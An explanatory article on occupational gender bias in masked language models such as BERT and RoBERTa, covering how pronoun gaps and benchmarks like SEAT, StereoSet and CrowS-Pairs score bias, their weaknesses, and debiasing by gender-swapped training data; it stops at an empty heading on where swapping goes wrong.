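# How well debiasing methods reduce gender bias in masked language models

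## Masked language models and the occupations they assign to men and women

A masked language model is a neural network that learns to fill blanks in text from the words on both sides of each blank. The best-known example is BERT, which Google released in October 2018; RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT are variants of it. People mostly use these models to turn sentences into numbers that other software can use to sort, label or search documents, and seldom to write text. The models learn from large collections of human writing, including which words tend to occur near "he" and which near "she". BERT gives "she" a higher probability than "he" when it fills the blank in "___ is a nurse", and the reverse in "___ is an engineer". Researchers have proposed many methods for weakening such links, known as debiasing methods. How well they work depends a good deal on how one defines success.

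### How the model fills a blank

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced the training method in *BERT*. They took about 3.3 billion words of English from Wikipedia and a collection of books, and split the text into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000. A common word is one token, and a rarer word is split into several. The training program picks 15 percent of the tokens at random. It replaces 80 percent of these with a mask token, swaps 10 percent for random tokens and leaves 10 percent unchanged. The model is trained to predict the original token at every chosen position. The method includes random and unchanged tokens because the ordinary text that the model processes later contains no mask tokens.

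The cross-entropy loss penalizes wrong or hesitant guesses. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. Training adjusts the network's weights (110 million in the smaller BERT) to reduce this loss. The objective doesn't distinguish rules of English from habits of the people who wrote the text. If most sentences about nurses contain "she", a model that gives "she" a higher probability near "nurse" gets a lower loss.

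Take the sentence "___ is a nurse". The model converts each token, including the mask token in the blank, into a list of numbers called a vector. A stack of layers then updates every vector with information from all the others, so that by the last layer the vector at the blank reflects the word "nurse". From that vector the model computes one score for each of the 30,000 vocabulary entries. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Reading off two of them gives the pronoun gap:

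pronoun gap = P(he) − P(she)

A positive gap means the model leans towards "he", a negative gap means it leans towards "she", and zero means the two are equally likely. *Adversarial Examples Generation for Reducing Implicit Gender Bias in Pre-trained Models* (2021) reports BERT's output for "___ stands up next to someone", a sentence with no occupation in it. "He" received 43.5 percent and "she" 19.5 percent, a gap of 24 points. A raw gap for "nurse" or "engineer" therefore combines the effect of the occupation with a general lean towards "he". Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, correct for this by comparing each pronoun's probability with its probability when the occupation is hidden too.

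The gap is also small whenever both probabilities are small, because it is a difference rather than a ratio. If a model gives "he" 4 percent and "she" 1 percent, the gap is only 3 points, although "he" is four times as likely.

### From vectors to a working system

A model's representations are the vectors it computes inside itself. The smaller BERT computes a vector of 768 numbers for every token at each of its 12 layers. These vectors depend on the sentence, so "nurse" has different vectors in "the nurse lost his keys" and "the nurse lost her keys". Older systems such as Word2Vec store one fixed vector per word, which is why researchers call these vectors static.

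BERT also places a special classification token, CLS, at the start of every input. The token's final vector, called the CLS vector, serves as a summary of the whole input. During training, Devlin and colleagues used this vector for a side task, judging whether one passage really followed another. They caution that the vector does not meaningfully represent a sentence without further training. RoBERTa's developers dropped the side task and trained on roughly ten times more data.

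All of this is pretraining, which needs no labels. Fine-tuning comes next. To build a program that sorts biographies by occupation, for example, a developer takes the pretrained model and adds a new output layer with one row of weights per occupation. Multiplying these rows by the CLS vector gives a score for each occupation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The developer then trains the whole network on labelled examples. Fine-tuning takes little computation. Devlin and colleagues could reproduce any of their results in an hour or less on one of Google's specialised processors.

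Fine-tuning matters for debiasing because the finished classifier drops the word-prediction layer, where the pronoun gap is measured, and works from the representations beneath it. Fine-tuning can also change every weight in the model, including any that a debiasing method has adjusted.

Chatbots use decoders, which read from left to right and generate text, but encoders such as BERT remain in use because many tasks do not require generation. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) still recommends encoders where the output is a label, a span of text or a retrieval score. *NeoMME* (2026) lists recent encoders, including ModernBERT and EuroBERT, and cites a comparison with matched training in which encoders outperformed decoders at classification and retrieval. *UltraBERT* (2026) presents a newer encoder for the same two uses. Researchers also use encoders to study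 other models. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) studied a generative model using three BERT-type classifiers. One of these labelled the gender of workers in the model's training text, so any gender bias in that classifier would affect the measurements.

### Where the associations come from, and how far they match the workforce

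The usual explanation for these associations is that the names of occupations occur near gendered words in the training text. Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) write in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* that a model may tie nursing to women if "nurse" appears mostly near female pronouns and names. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021) used this mechanism to plant biases of known size, by training BERT further on sentences with a fixed share of each pronoun per occupation, for instance 60 percent "he" for nurses.

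However, word counts probably don't fully explain these biases. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) tracked the ratio of "he" to "she" for 923 professions at 29 points during BERT's pretraining and 62 points during RoBERTa's. The biases rose and fell during training, so the result depends partly on when training stops.

The text in turn reflects, at least partly, who does which job. Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020), in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, picked 60 professions from United States labour statistics: 20 held almost entirely by women, 20 almost entirely by men, and 20 split about evenly. They measured how much each profession raised or lowered the probability BERT gave to words such as "son" or "mother", on a logarithmic scale where zero means no effect. Female-dominated jobs raised the female words (0.50) and lowered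 the male ones (−0.68). Male-dominated jobs did the reverse, with −0.83 for female words and 0.16 for male. These scores match the workforce, but the scores for the balanced jobs were much like those for male-dominated jobs, with −0.35 for female words and 0.05 for male.

Kurita and colleagues found a broader bias toward men. They tested job titles from the 1,000 highest-paid entries in a Maryland county's payroll, and the model linked 88.5 percent of them more strongly to "he" than to "she". It did the same for 80.0 percent of flattering adjectives and 78.9 percent of unflattering ones, which suggests a general tendency to favor "he" more than a specific association between men and good qualities.

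Parra (2024), in *UnMASKed*, examined seven whole fields of work using 700 job-market sentences, 100 per field, each with a missing pronoun. For each sentence, Parra compared the total probability of "he", "him" and "his" with that of "she", "her" and "hers". The scores below are roughly the chance that a male total drawn from a field exceeds a female one. A score of 1 means a complete male lean, 0 a complete female lean, and 0.5 no lean.

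| Field | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT | Multilingual DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Finance | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| Sports | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Service management | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| Health and wellbeing | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Art and design | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Fashion | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

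Parra had classed art and design, service management and fashion as stereotypically female, but only fashion leaned female in the three English-only models. Across three pairs of models, the multilingual version was closer to neutral in almost 67 percent of the comparisons, which Parra reads as a sign of reduced bias. The results for multilingual DistilBERT, in the last column, call for some caution about that reading. The model has no lean on sports and only a slight one on finance, but it leans strongly female on fashion and on art and design, and it ranks the fields in nearly the same order as BERT. Much of the change looks like a shift towards "she" across all fields, with the differences between them still in place.

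A model can be judged by how closely it matches the actual workforce or by how evenly it associates occupations with men and women. *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data* (Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2023) does both. Its descriptive score counts occupations where the model's gender balance agrees with official statistics, and its normative score counts those where the balance lies between 45 and 55 percent for each gender. On American occupations, the smaller BERT scored 43 percent on the descriptive measure and 17 percent on the normative one, while the smaller RoBERTa scored 43 percent and 0.15 percent.

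All of RoBERTa's descriptive matches, and nearly all of BERT's, came from occupations that women dominate. A model would produce this pattern if it favored women for almost every occupation, the opposite of what Kurita and colleagues saw in BERT. The difference most likely comes from the test, because Touileb and colleagues average over subjects such as "the aunt" and "the ladies", and their score has no equivalent of Kurita's baseline correction. Whether a model appears to favor men or women can therefore depend on how it is tested. Most debiasing work assumes that the target should be fifty-fifty.

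### Stereotype and factual gender

A pronoun gap is sometimes correct. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, use pairs of sentences like these:

- "The woman is nice, isn't ___"
- "The nurse is nice, isn't ___"

The word "woman" specifies a gender, known as factual gender, so a competent model should strongly favour "she" in the first sentence. "Nurse" doesn't specify one, so a lean towards "she" in the second sentence is a stereotype. The ideal model has a large gap between "she" and "he" in the first sentence and no gap in the second. *Dual Debiasing* (2025) adds that factual gender matters even more in languages such as German, Czech and Russian, which mark gender in the forms of many words.

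It is hard to remove gender stereotypes from a model without also damaging its knowledge of factual gender. Veloso and Schütze switched off the individual units most responsible for stereotyped predictions in two decoder models, and the models became much worse at factual gender as well. They did not test BERT, but *DiFair* (Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar, 2023) provides related evidence for masked models. It uses 1,522 sentences with no gender cue and 984 with a real one. DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa, smaller models that learned by imitating BERT and RoBERTa, scored about 20 and 30 percent more neutral than the originals on the sentences without a cue, but their scores dropped by more than 25 percent on the sentences with one. They had become worse at filling blanks in general and gave gendered words less probability, which shrank the gap between male and female words and would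 look like reduced bias in a test with only the neutral sentences.

### What debiasing can aim at

The literature uses "debiased" for at least three different achievements:

1. **Equal pronouns.** Where the sentence states no gender, "he" and "she" get the same probability.
2. **No recoverable gender.** A probe, meaning a small classifier or clustering test, cannot tell from the representation of "nurse" or "engineer" which way the word leans.
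3. **Equal treatment.** A task system built on the model serves men and women equally well, for example when it matches biographies to occupations.

Hossain and colleagues nearly equalized male and female pronouns for most occupations in BERT by training it further on sentences in both a male and a female version. Before this training, engineers and scientists scored 0.75 to 0.85 for masculine words, and nurses and secretaries scored 0.70 to 0.80 for feminine ones. Afterwards, most occupations scored near 0.5. The only task they then tested was classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the model's general quality held up, but this test does not measure whether a hiring tool would treat women and men alike. They also did not probe the model's representations.

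*From Inclusive Language to Inclusive AI* (Bartl and Leavy, 2024) clearly shows that gender can remain recoverable after debiasing improves an association score, though in static word vectors rather than a masked language model. Bartl and Leavy used a standard method that finds the direction separating male from female words and sets that component to zero in neutral words. The association score fell to about zero on four of five gender tests. They also used a clustering program to split the original model's 1,000 most gendered words into male-leaning and female-leaning groups. It grouped 66 percent correctly before debiasing and 93 percent after. A trained classifier got all of them right. Gender information was evidently spread over more directions than the one the method erased.

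Recoverable gender information does not guarantee unequal treatment, since a classifier may not use it. Removing all of it may not be desirable either, because the model could then not fill the blank in "My sister lost ___ keys". Equal treatment is also hard to achieve, because the task system learns from its own training examples as well as from the pretrained model. Even balancing those examples may not be enough. Kurita and colleagues trained a BERT-based system to work out whom a pronoun refers to, using equal numbers of male and female pronouns, and it still classified female pronouns as referring to nobody in the sentence more often than male ones.

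### Two genders only

Nearly all of this research covers only two genders. Touileb and colleagues used two because their census figures have only two categories. Parra left out "they" and newer pronouns after exploratory runs gave no consistent results. A model can have a pronoun gap of zero and still give singular "they" almost no probability, so a system built on it may misgender non-binary people every time without affecting its bias score. The labour statistics also record only two genders, so "matching the workforce" has no meaning for workers outside those categories.

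Two studies are partial exceptions. Veloso and Schütze recorded the probability of "they" as a third option in their pronoun sentences. Bartl and Leavy went further and trained word vectors on text in which "they" had replaced "he" and "she" throughout, but they used the usual binary measures, which compare male words with female ones, because theirs was a proof-of-concept study.

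## How benchmarks score gender bias, and how far the scores can be trusted

A pronoun gap describes only one sentence, so researchers use benchmarks to compare whole models, or one model before and after debiasing. A benchmark is a fixed set of words or sentences with a rule that turns a model's output on them into a single number. The benchmarks below are intrinsic measures, meaning they score the language model itself, while extrinsic measures score a task system built on it. Most debiasing studies report two or three intrinsic measures, which often give conflicting results, sometimes about whether a given model is biased at all.

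### SEAT: comparing vectors

The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) compares a model's representations, not its predictions. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adapted it from a test for static word vectors, which is itself based on the implicit association test that psychologists give to people. SEAT uses four sets of words, which in the version about gender and work are two sets of targets, male names (X) and female names (Y), and two sets of attributes, career words (A) and family words (B). Each word goes into bland sentences such as "This is ___" or "___ is here", and the model turns each sentence into one vector. For BERT, May and colleagues used the CLS vector.

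The test measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a sentence vector w containing one of the names, the association is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

A positive value means that the name lies closer to the career sentences than to the family ones. The effect size then compares male with female names:

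d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] ÷ standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over X and Y together

Zero means no difference between the groups, and the largest possible value is 2. To see whether chance could explain the result, a program repeatedly splits the names into two random groups of equal size. The p-value is the share of these splits that produce a bigger difference than the real groups do.

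On this test, a simple average of static word vectors had an effect size of 1.74 for associating men with careers and women with families. The larger BERT model's effect size was 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. Taken at face value, this result means BERT has almost no such bias, which is hard to reconcile with its strong tendency towards "he" for well-paid job titles.

May and colleagues did not take this result at face value, because BERT's results were inconsistent. One of their tests sets mathematics against art and another sets science against art, so the two should give similar results, but BERT's p-values were 0.00001 and 0.14. The results also varied with the choice of sentence. The effect size for linking men more than women with competence was 0.39 in bland sentences and 1.17 in the sentence "___ is an engineer", although the second figure was no longer significant after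 a correction for the number of tests. May and colleagues suspect that cosine is a poor measure of similarity for models of this kind, or that the bland sentences carry more meaning than they seem to.

Their conclusion about SEAT applies to every measure in this section: "It can detect presence of bias, but not its absence." A large effect is evidence of a link between the tested words, but a small one may only mean that the chosen words and sentences missed it. Two later studies criticize SEAT more strongly. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) calls it ineffective for BERT, partly because the results became erratic when the sentences contained more context. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, found no significant gender bias in the generative model GPT-2 on any of six SEAT tests, which they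 count against SEAT.

### Kurita's template score: correcting for common pronouns

Kurita and colleagues went back to the blank. Their correction for the model's general lean towards "he", which the previous section mentioned, works like this:

1. Record the probability of "he" in "___ is a programmer".
2. Hide the occupation too, and record the probability of "he" in the first blank of "___ is a ___".
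3. Divide the first number by the second and take the logarithm. The result is positive if "programmer" makes "he" more likely.
4. Do the same for "she", and subtract.

As a formula:

score = log [P(he | occupation) ÷ P(he | occupation hidden)] − log [P(she | occupation) ÷ P(she | occupation hidden)]

In an invented example, a model gives "he" a probability of 0.30 and "she" 0.25 in "___ is a nurse", but 0.40 and 0.20 when the occupation is hidden. "He" is still 5 percentage points more likely than "she" in the first case, but including "nurse" lowers the probability of "he" by a quarter and raises that of "she" by a quarter. The score is therefore −0.51, which indicates a female lean. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) shows how to combine many such scores into an effect size like SEAT's.

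Kurita and colleagues report that their score exposes bias better than cosine measures do. But a score of zero means only that the occupation doesn't change the relative probabilities of "he" and "she". A model that gave "he" a probability of 0.40 and "she" 0.20 for every occupation would score zero on all of them, despite always giving "he" the higher probability. The score is therefore better for studying stereotypes than for testing whether a model gives both pronouns equal probability.

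*Hurtful Words* (2020) applied the score to language models for clinical notes. Many illnesses are more common in one sex, so a significant score doesn't necessarily mean unintended bias. The study compared its results with published disease rates and patient records. The same problem applies to occupations, since men and women aren't evenly distributed across them.

The sentences are also artificial, and the researcher has to choose the test words in advance. The basic method handles only single words, so it can't score terms such as "construction worker". *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?* (2022) avoided this limit by scoring one word of each compound, such as "curtain" for "shower curtain". Using a blank for each word did no better.

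### StereoSet and the model that guesses

Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020) wanted more natural sentences for *StereoSet*, so they had crowdworkers in the United States write them. For each target term, a worker wrote a sentence with a blank and three words to fill it. For example, "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" has the options "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (unrelated). Five other workers checked each item, and the 83 percent of items on which at least three agreed about the labels were kept. The full set has 16,995 items on gender, profession, race and religion. In half of them the options are whole follow-up sentences, but later studies of masked models mostly use the fill-in-the-blank half.

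The model assigns a log probability to each option in the blank. If an option consists of several tokens, the program averages over them. Two percentages come out of this:

- The **stereotype score** is the percentage of items in which the stereotype gets a higher probability than the anti-stereotype. The target is 50.
- The **language modelling score** is the percentage of comparisons in which a meaningful option beats the unrelated one. The target is 100.

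Nadeem and colleagues compute a stereotype score and a language modelling score for each target term, then average each score over the terms. The smaller BERT scored 58.3 for stereotyping and 85.4 for language modelling over all four domains.

StereoSet offers little direct evidence about occupations and gender. Its "profession" domain contains stereotypes about people in a profession, such as the idea that software developers are nerds, and does not test which gender a model assigns to the job. Its gender domain covers 40 terms such as "mother" and "grandfather".

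The stereotype score also has the well-known weakness that a model picking between the two options at random will on average get a perfect 50, despite having learned nothing about language. Nadeem and colleagues included such a model among their baselines. Meade and colleagues point out that a debiasing method can therefore improve a stereotype score just by making the model worse. Ordinary models can show a similar pattern. The smaller RoBERTa had a stereotype score of 50.5, the best of any real model that Nadeem and colleagues tested, but its language modelling score was only 68.2.

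Their answer was to combine the two numbers:

combined score = language modelling score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) ÷ 50

On the combined score, an ideal model gets 100, a fully stereotyped one gets 0, and a random one gets 50. The score penalises pure guessing, but a model can still offset some loss of language ability by becoming less biased. BERT's combined score was 71.2. A damaged version with a stereotype score of 50 and a language modelling score of 72 would score slightly higher, at 72, even though it had lost more than a third of BERT's lead over chance at telling meaningful text from nonsense. The stereotype and language modelling scores are therefore safer to read separately.

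Nadeem and colleagues also admit that their target treats every preference as a bias. In "The chef made ___ food", a model should arguably favor "delicious" over "disgusting", but doing so counts as stereotyping.

### CrowS-Pairs: scoring the words that stay the same

Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) argue in *CrowS-Pairs* that StereoSet scores the wrong words. Their benchmark has 1,508 sentence pairs, 262 of them about gender, and the sentences in each pair differ only in the words that identify a group. Their example pairs "John ran into his old football friend" with "Shaniqua ran into her old football friend". StereoSet's rule would hide the name and measure its probability, so "John" may score higher simply because it is more common in the training text.

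So they leave the changed words in view and score the words that both sentences share. A program hides one shared word at a time, records the log probability of the right word given everything else in the sentence, and adds up the results:

score(S) = sum of log P(u | all other words in S), over the unchanged words u

The benchmark score is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotypical sentence gets the higher total. The target is again 50. On the gender pairs, the smaller BERT scored 58.0, the larger RoBERTa 57.3 and the largest ALBERT 64.9.

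The two rules can produce opposite results for the same pair of sentences, as this table shows for "He is an engineer" and "She is an engineer". All the probabilities in the table are invented.

| | "He is an engineer" | "She is an engineer" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the pronoun when hidden | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Probability of "is" when hidden | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability of "an" when hidden | 0.95 | 0.95 |
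| Probability of "engineer" when hidden | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| **StereoSet rule:** log probability of the pronoun | −0.69 | −1.61 |
| **CrowS-Pairs rule:** sum of the logs for the other three words | −4.76 | −4.58 |

Under the StereoSet rule, the "he" sentence scores higher and the pair counts as stereotyped, because the invented model gives "he" a higher probability than "she" in almost any sentence. Under the CrowS-Pairs rule, the "she" sentence scores higher and the pair counts as anti-stereotyped, because the model gives "engineer" a slightly higher probability after "she". If the model gives "he" a probability of 0.45 and "she" 0.15 with the occupation hidden, Kurita's correction produces a template score of −0.18, a slight female lean that agrees with the CrowS-Pairs result.

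The StereoSet rule is suited to finding out which pronoun the model will put in the blank, and the other rule to finding out whether the model treats engineering as less likely for a woman. A debiasing method that only lowers the general preference for "he" could improve the StereoSet result without changing the other.

Studies do not always score CrowS-Pairs with its own rule, so two papers that report a "CrowS-Pairs score" may have measured different things. Meade and colleagues, for example, doubted that the summed probabilities were well calibrated, so they scored the sentences by hiding the changed words, much as StereoSet does.

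### AUL and AULA: hiding nothing

In *Unmasking the Mask*, Kaneko and Bollegala (2022) object to both rules because they hide words, which removes information. The model then often guesses badly, and they see little point in measuring bias from bad guesses. CrowS-Pairs also hides a different word at each step, so the context keeps changing. And a finished classifier normally reads sentences with no words hidden.

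Their measure, All Unmasked Likelihood (AUL), gives the model the whole sentence and has it predict every word from that:

AUL(S) = (1 ÷ number of words) × sum of log P(w | S), over all words w in S

The variant AULA multiplies each term by the word's average attention weight, a number inside the model that reflects how much the word contributes to the other words' vectors. This is meant to make "the" count for less than "nurse". As before, the bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotypical sentence gets the higher value.

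BERT's top prediction matched the right word 63 percent of the time under the CrowS-Pairs rule and 83 percent under AUL. On StereoSet, it matched 2 percent of the time under the benchmark's own rule and 92 percent under AUL. The StereoSet comparison is a little unfair, because a blank such as "The chess player was ___" has many reasonable answers and the benchmark accepts only two.

Kaneko and Bollegala provide a better argument with a test that masked every word of the CrowS-Pairs sentences. RoBERTa still scored 65 on pairs they class as biased towards advantaged groups and 37 on pairs biased towards disadvantaged groups. Because the masked input contained no stereotypes, the 28-point difference must come largely from how common the hidden words are. Under AUL, the difference was 13 points.

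A model that can see a word can predict it by copying it, without using the context. To test whether BERT does this, Kaneko and Bollegala shuffled the words of each sentence. Word order would not matter if BERT were only copying, but its accuracy fell from 83 to 70 percent on CrowS-Pairs and from 92 to 62 percent on StereoSet, so context plays some part. But BERT still recovered most words from the scrambled text, which strongly suggests copying. Its pretraining rewards copying, because a tenth of the tokens it must predict are left unchanged in the input.

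Six annotators had rated each CrowS-Pairs item, and Kaneko and Bollegala also tested how well each measure separated the items that most annotators found biased from the rest. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, AULA reached 0.71 with BERT, AUL 0.68, the CrowS-Pairs rule 0.57 and the StereoSet rule 0.45. AULA did best, but its agreement with the annotators was still modest.

BERT's measured bias depends heavily on the scoring rule. On the StereoSet sentences, the model scored 57.3 under the original rule, which indicates clear bias, and 50.3 under AUL, which is almost exactly neutral.

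### Scores from prediction quality

Zalkikar and Chandra (2025), in *Measuring Social Biases in Masked Language Models by Proxy of Prediction Quality*, defend the mask. Filling blanks is the task these models trained on, so they consider it a reasonable place to look for bias. Their program hides every word in turn, changed and unchanged alike, and measures how far the model's best guess beats the true word:

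ΔP = log P(best guess) − log P(true word)

The result is zero when the model's best guess is right, and it grows as the prediction gets worse. A lower average over a sentence means that the model predicts the sentence better, which Zalkikar and Chandra treat as a preference for that sentence. A second version, ΔPA, adds attention weights, and two other scores use the rank of the true word instead of its probability. The bias score is again a percentage of pairs.

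They applied the old and new measures to all nine kinds of bias in CrowS-Pairs, using the smaller BERT and RoBERTa:

| Measure | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs rule | 60.5 | 59.4 |
| AUL | 48.3 | 58.8 |
| AULA | 48.2 | 58.1 |
| ΔP | 60.1 | 59.9 |
| ΔPA | 60.8 | 60.2 |

The measures agree about RoBERTa but not about BERT. The three that mask words show a clear stereotypical bias in BERT, while the two that mask nothing show a slight bias in the opposite direction. More scores cannot show which result is correct, because nobody knows BERT's true level of bias.

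Zalkikar and Chandra therefore created cases in which the direction of change was known. They further trained each of four models either on the CrowS-Pairs sentences biased against disadvantaged groups, which should increase bias, or on the opposite sentences, which should reduce it. With four models, nine kinds of bias and two directions, each measure was tested 72 times. ΔP, ΔPA and one of the rank scores identified the right direction every time, and the other rank score did so 99 percent of the time. The CrowS-Pairs rule was right 94 percent of the time, AUL 93 percent and AULA 88 percent.

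This is the most direct test of the measures so far, but its design favors the ones that did best. The models were trained on the same sentences later used to test them, and the training masked words, as the new measures do. The experiment shows that scores based on prediction quality detect a strong, deliberate change in bias. It is weaker evidence that they would detect a faint stereotype left behind by a debiasing method, or that 60 is the correct score for an unmodified BERT.

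### What a percentage of pairs leaves out

All the stereotype scores above count the pairs in which the stereotypical sentence scores higher, regardless of the margin. *Robust Evaluation Measures for Evaluating Social Biases in Masked Language Models* (Liu, 2024) gives an example with four pairs. The stereotypical sentences score 0.4, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.8, and their partners score 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. The stereotypical sentence scores higher in two of the four pairs, so the result is a perfect 50. But it is ahead by an average of 0.7 in those two pairs and behind by only 0.1 in the others.

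Liu also tested how stable the percentages are by drawing random subsets of CrowS-Pairs and ranking BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on each. With AUL, the ranking differed from the full-set ranking at every subset size except 80 percent, and with the CrowS-Pairs rule it differed at 30 and 60 percent.

Liu's alternative fits one bell curve to the scores of the stereotypical sentences and another to the scores of the sentences paired with them, and compares the two curves. One of its two measures, KLS, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution approximates another. The divergence usually changes depending on which curve is the reference, so there are two values. KLS is the larger value as a percentage of their sum, and the target is 50. The KLS rankings stayed the same at every subset size.

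However, KLS can miss severe bias. When two bell curves have the same width, the divergence is the same in both directions, no matter how far apart they are. A model that favored every stereotypical sentence by the same large margin would therefore get a perfect score of 50. Liu's other measure, JSS, does reflect the distance between the curves, so KLS should not be used without it.

Small samples make any of these scores less reliable. CrowS-Pairs has only 262 gender pairs, so a model that picked at random would score between about 44 and 56 95 percent of the time. A drop of two or three points after debiasing could easily be noise.

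Chance in how a model is trained can also affect its score. Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021), in *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, compared BERT models whose pretraining differed only in small details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights. The same diagnostic tests gave substantially different results from one model to the next. Meade and colleagues cite this as a reason for caution about StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs.

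Comparing one copy of BERT before and after debiasing avoids part of the problem, because both measurements share the same starting point. But it can't show that the method would work as well on another copy. Claims that BERT is more or less biased than RoBERTa are even less reliable, because they usually rely on one copy of each.

### Faulty test pairs

A better scoring formula cannot fix a flawed test sentence. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examines whether the items in StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and two benchmarks for working out whom a pronoun refers to, WinoBias and Winogender, measure stereotyping at all. It lists the ways in which items fail, and *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) counts 22 pitfalls in that list.

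Some pairs contain no stereotype. In one that Liu quotes from the inventory, a man has a hunch that the horse he has bet on will win, and the two versions differ only in whether the horse is Scottish or American. A preference for either version does not seem to reveal any harm.

In other pairs, the two versions aren't equally likely. Kaneko and Bollegala point to a CrowS-Pairs item in which Kenny is late because he was shopping for a new phone in one version and a new dress in the other. Men do buy phones more often than dresses, so a model could give the phone version a higher probability without being biased about what men should buy. StereoSet items such as "Her mother was very ___", with the options "nurturing" and "masculine", change the trait but not the gender, and "masculine" isn't the opposite of "nurturing".

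Flawed items are common in both benchmarks. When Nangia and colleagues had annotators check samples, the annotators accepted 80 percent of the CrowS-Pairs items and 62 percent of the StereoSet items. Kaneko and Bollegala kept using both benchmarks despite the criticism because other researchers use them, which at least keeps results comparable.

### Why StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs disagree

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar tried to repair the gender items instead. An expert annotator, who didn't know which benchmark each item came from, labelled the items' faults using Blodgett and colleagues' list. The annotator then corrected or discarded items, and rewrote the rest so that only the gender changes between the two versions. For example, "Her mother was very nurturing/masculine" became two pairs, one comparing a nurturing mother with a nurturing father and the other comparing a masculine mother with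 a masculine father. After editing, 410 of the 462 original items remained.

They then scored about twenty original and debiased versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on both benchmarks, using the same scoring rule so that differences in scoring could not cause the benchmarks to disagree. If the benchmarks measured the same thing, they should rank the models in much the same order. Rank correlation measures how similar the two orders are, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

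| Version of the two benchmarks | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Original items | 0.33 | 0.174 |
| Edited items | 0.45 | 0.048 |
| Edited items, balanced by type of stereotype | 0.67 | 0.001 |

Repairing the items brought CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet somewhat closer to agreement, but balancing the types of stereotype they test helped more. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar sorted the items into four types from social psychology: personality traits, attitudes and beliefs, roles and behaviors, and physical characteristics. Roles and behaviors made up 53.5 percent of CrowS-Pairs but only 22 percent of StereoSet, where attitudes and beliefs were the largest group. A model with strong stereotypes about what women do and weak ones about what women are like would therefore score as more biased on CrowS-Pairs. Counting each type equally removed much of the disagreement between the benchmarks.

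Even with a correlation of 0.67, the two benchmarks can disagree considerably. The correlation may also be less reliable than it looks, because the models are variants of a few originals rather than independent cases. The original ALBERT scored 50.3 on the edited CrowS-Pairs, close to the ideal of 50, but 62.2 on the edited StereoSet. After balancing, the scores were 51.7 and 61.0. A researcher who had used only CrowS-Pairs would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar warn about this kind of false negative, and Meade and colleagues caution that a score of 50 does not show that a model is unbiased.

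Agreement also varied widely by type of stereotype. The correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.79 for personality traits, but only 0.30 and not statistically significant for roles and behaviors, which include occupations. The two most common benchmarks therefore agree least on the stereotypes most relevant to whether a model still links jobs to one gender.

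## Further training on gender-swapped text or with more dropout

A model may link nurses with women because "nurse" occurs mostly near "she" in its training text. Training it further on text with "nurse" near "he" should weaken the link. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) produces such text by swapping the gendered words in existing sentences. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) introduced CDA, which many researchers now use. Another method instead raises dropout, a setting that switches off random parts of the network during training.

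### From a word list to a retrained model

CDA has four steps:

1. A researcher compiles a list of gendered word pairs, such as he/she, king/queen and nephew/niece. The original list had 124 pairs.
2. A program finds the sentences that contain a listed word and replaces the word with its partner.
3. The researcher chooses what to train on. One-sided CDA uses only the swapped sentences, while two-sided CDA uses both versions.
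4. The model trains on this text by filling blanks, as it did in pretraining. Some researchers continue training an existing model this way, and others train a new one from scratch.

Gender swapping turns "The nurse finished her shift" into "The nurse finished his shift". With the pronoun hidden, both sentences become "The nurse finished ___ shift", and the correct word is "her" in one and "his" in the other. A model that gives "her" a probability of 90 percent and "his" 10 percent has an average loss of 1.20 on the two sentences. Giving each 50 percent lowers the loss to 0.69, the minimum, so training moves the model towards equal probabilities. The swap has less effect when another word indicates the missing pronoun. In "The nurse said she had finished ___ shift", the model can predict the missing word from "she" and ignore "nurse".

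One-sided CDA can reverse a stereotype instead of removing it. If 80 percent of the nurses in the original text are women, 80 percent of those in the swapped text are men, and enough training on it would make the model associate nursing with men. Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) found in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* that one-sided CDA changed their bias scores more than two-sided CDA did, but sometimes reversed which gender a profession was linked to.

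### Where swapping goes wrong

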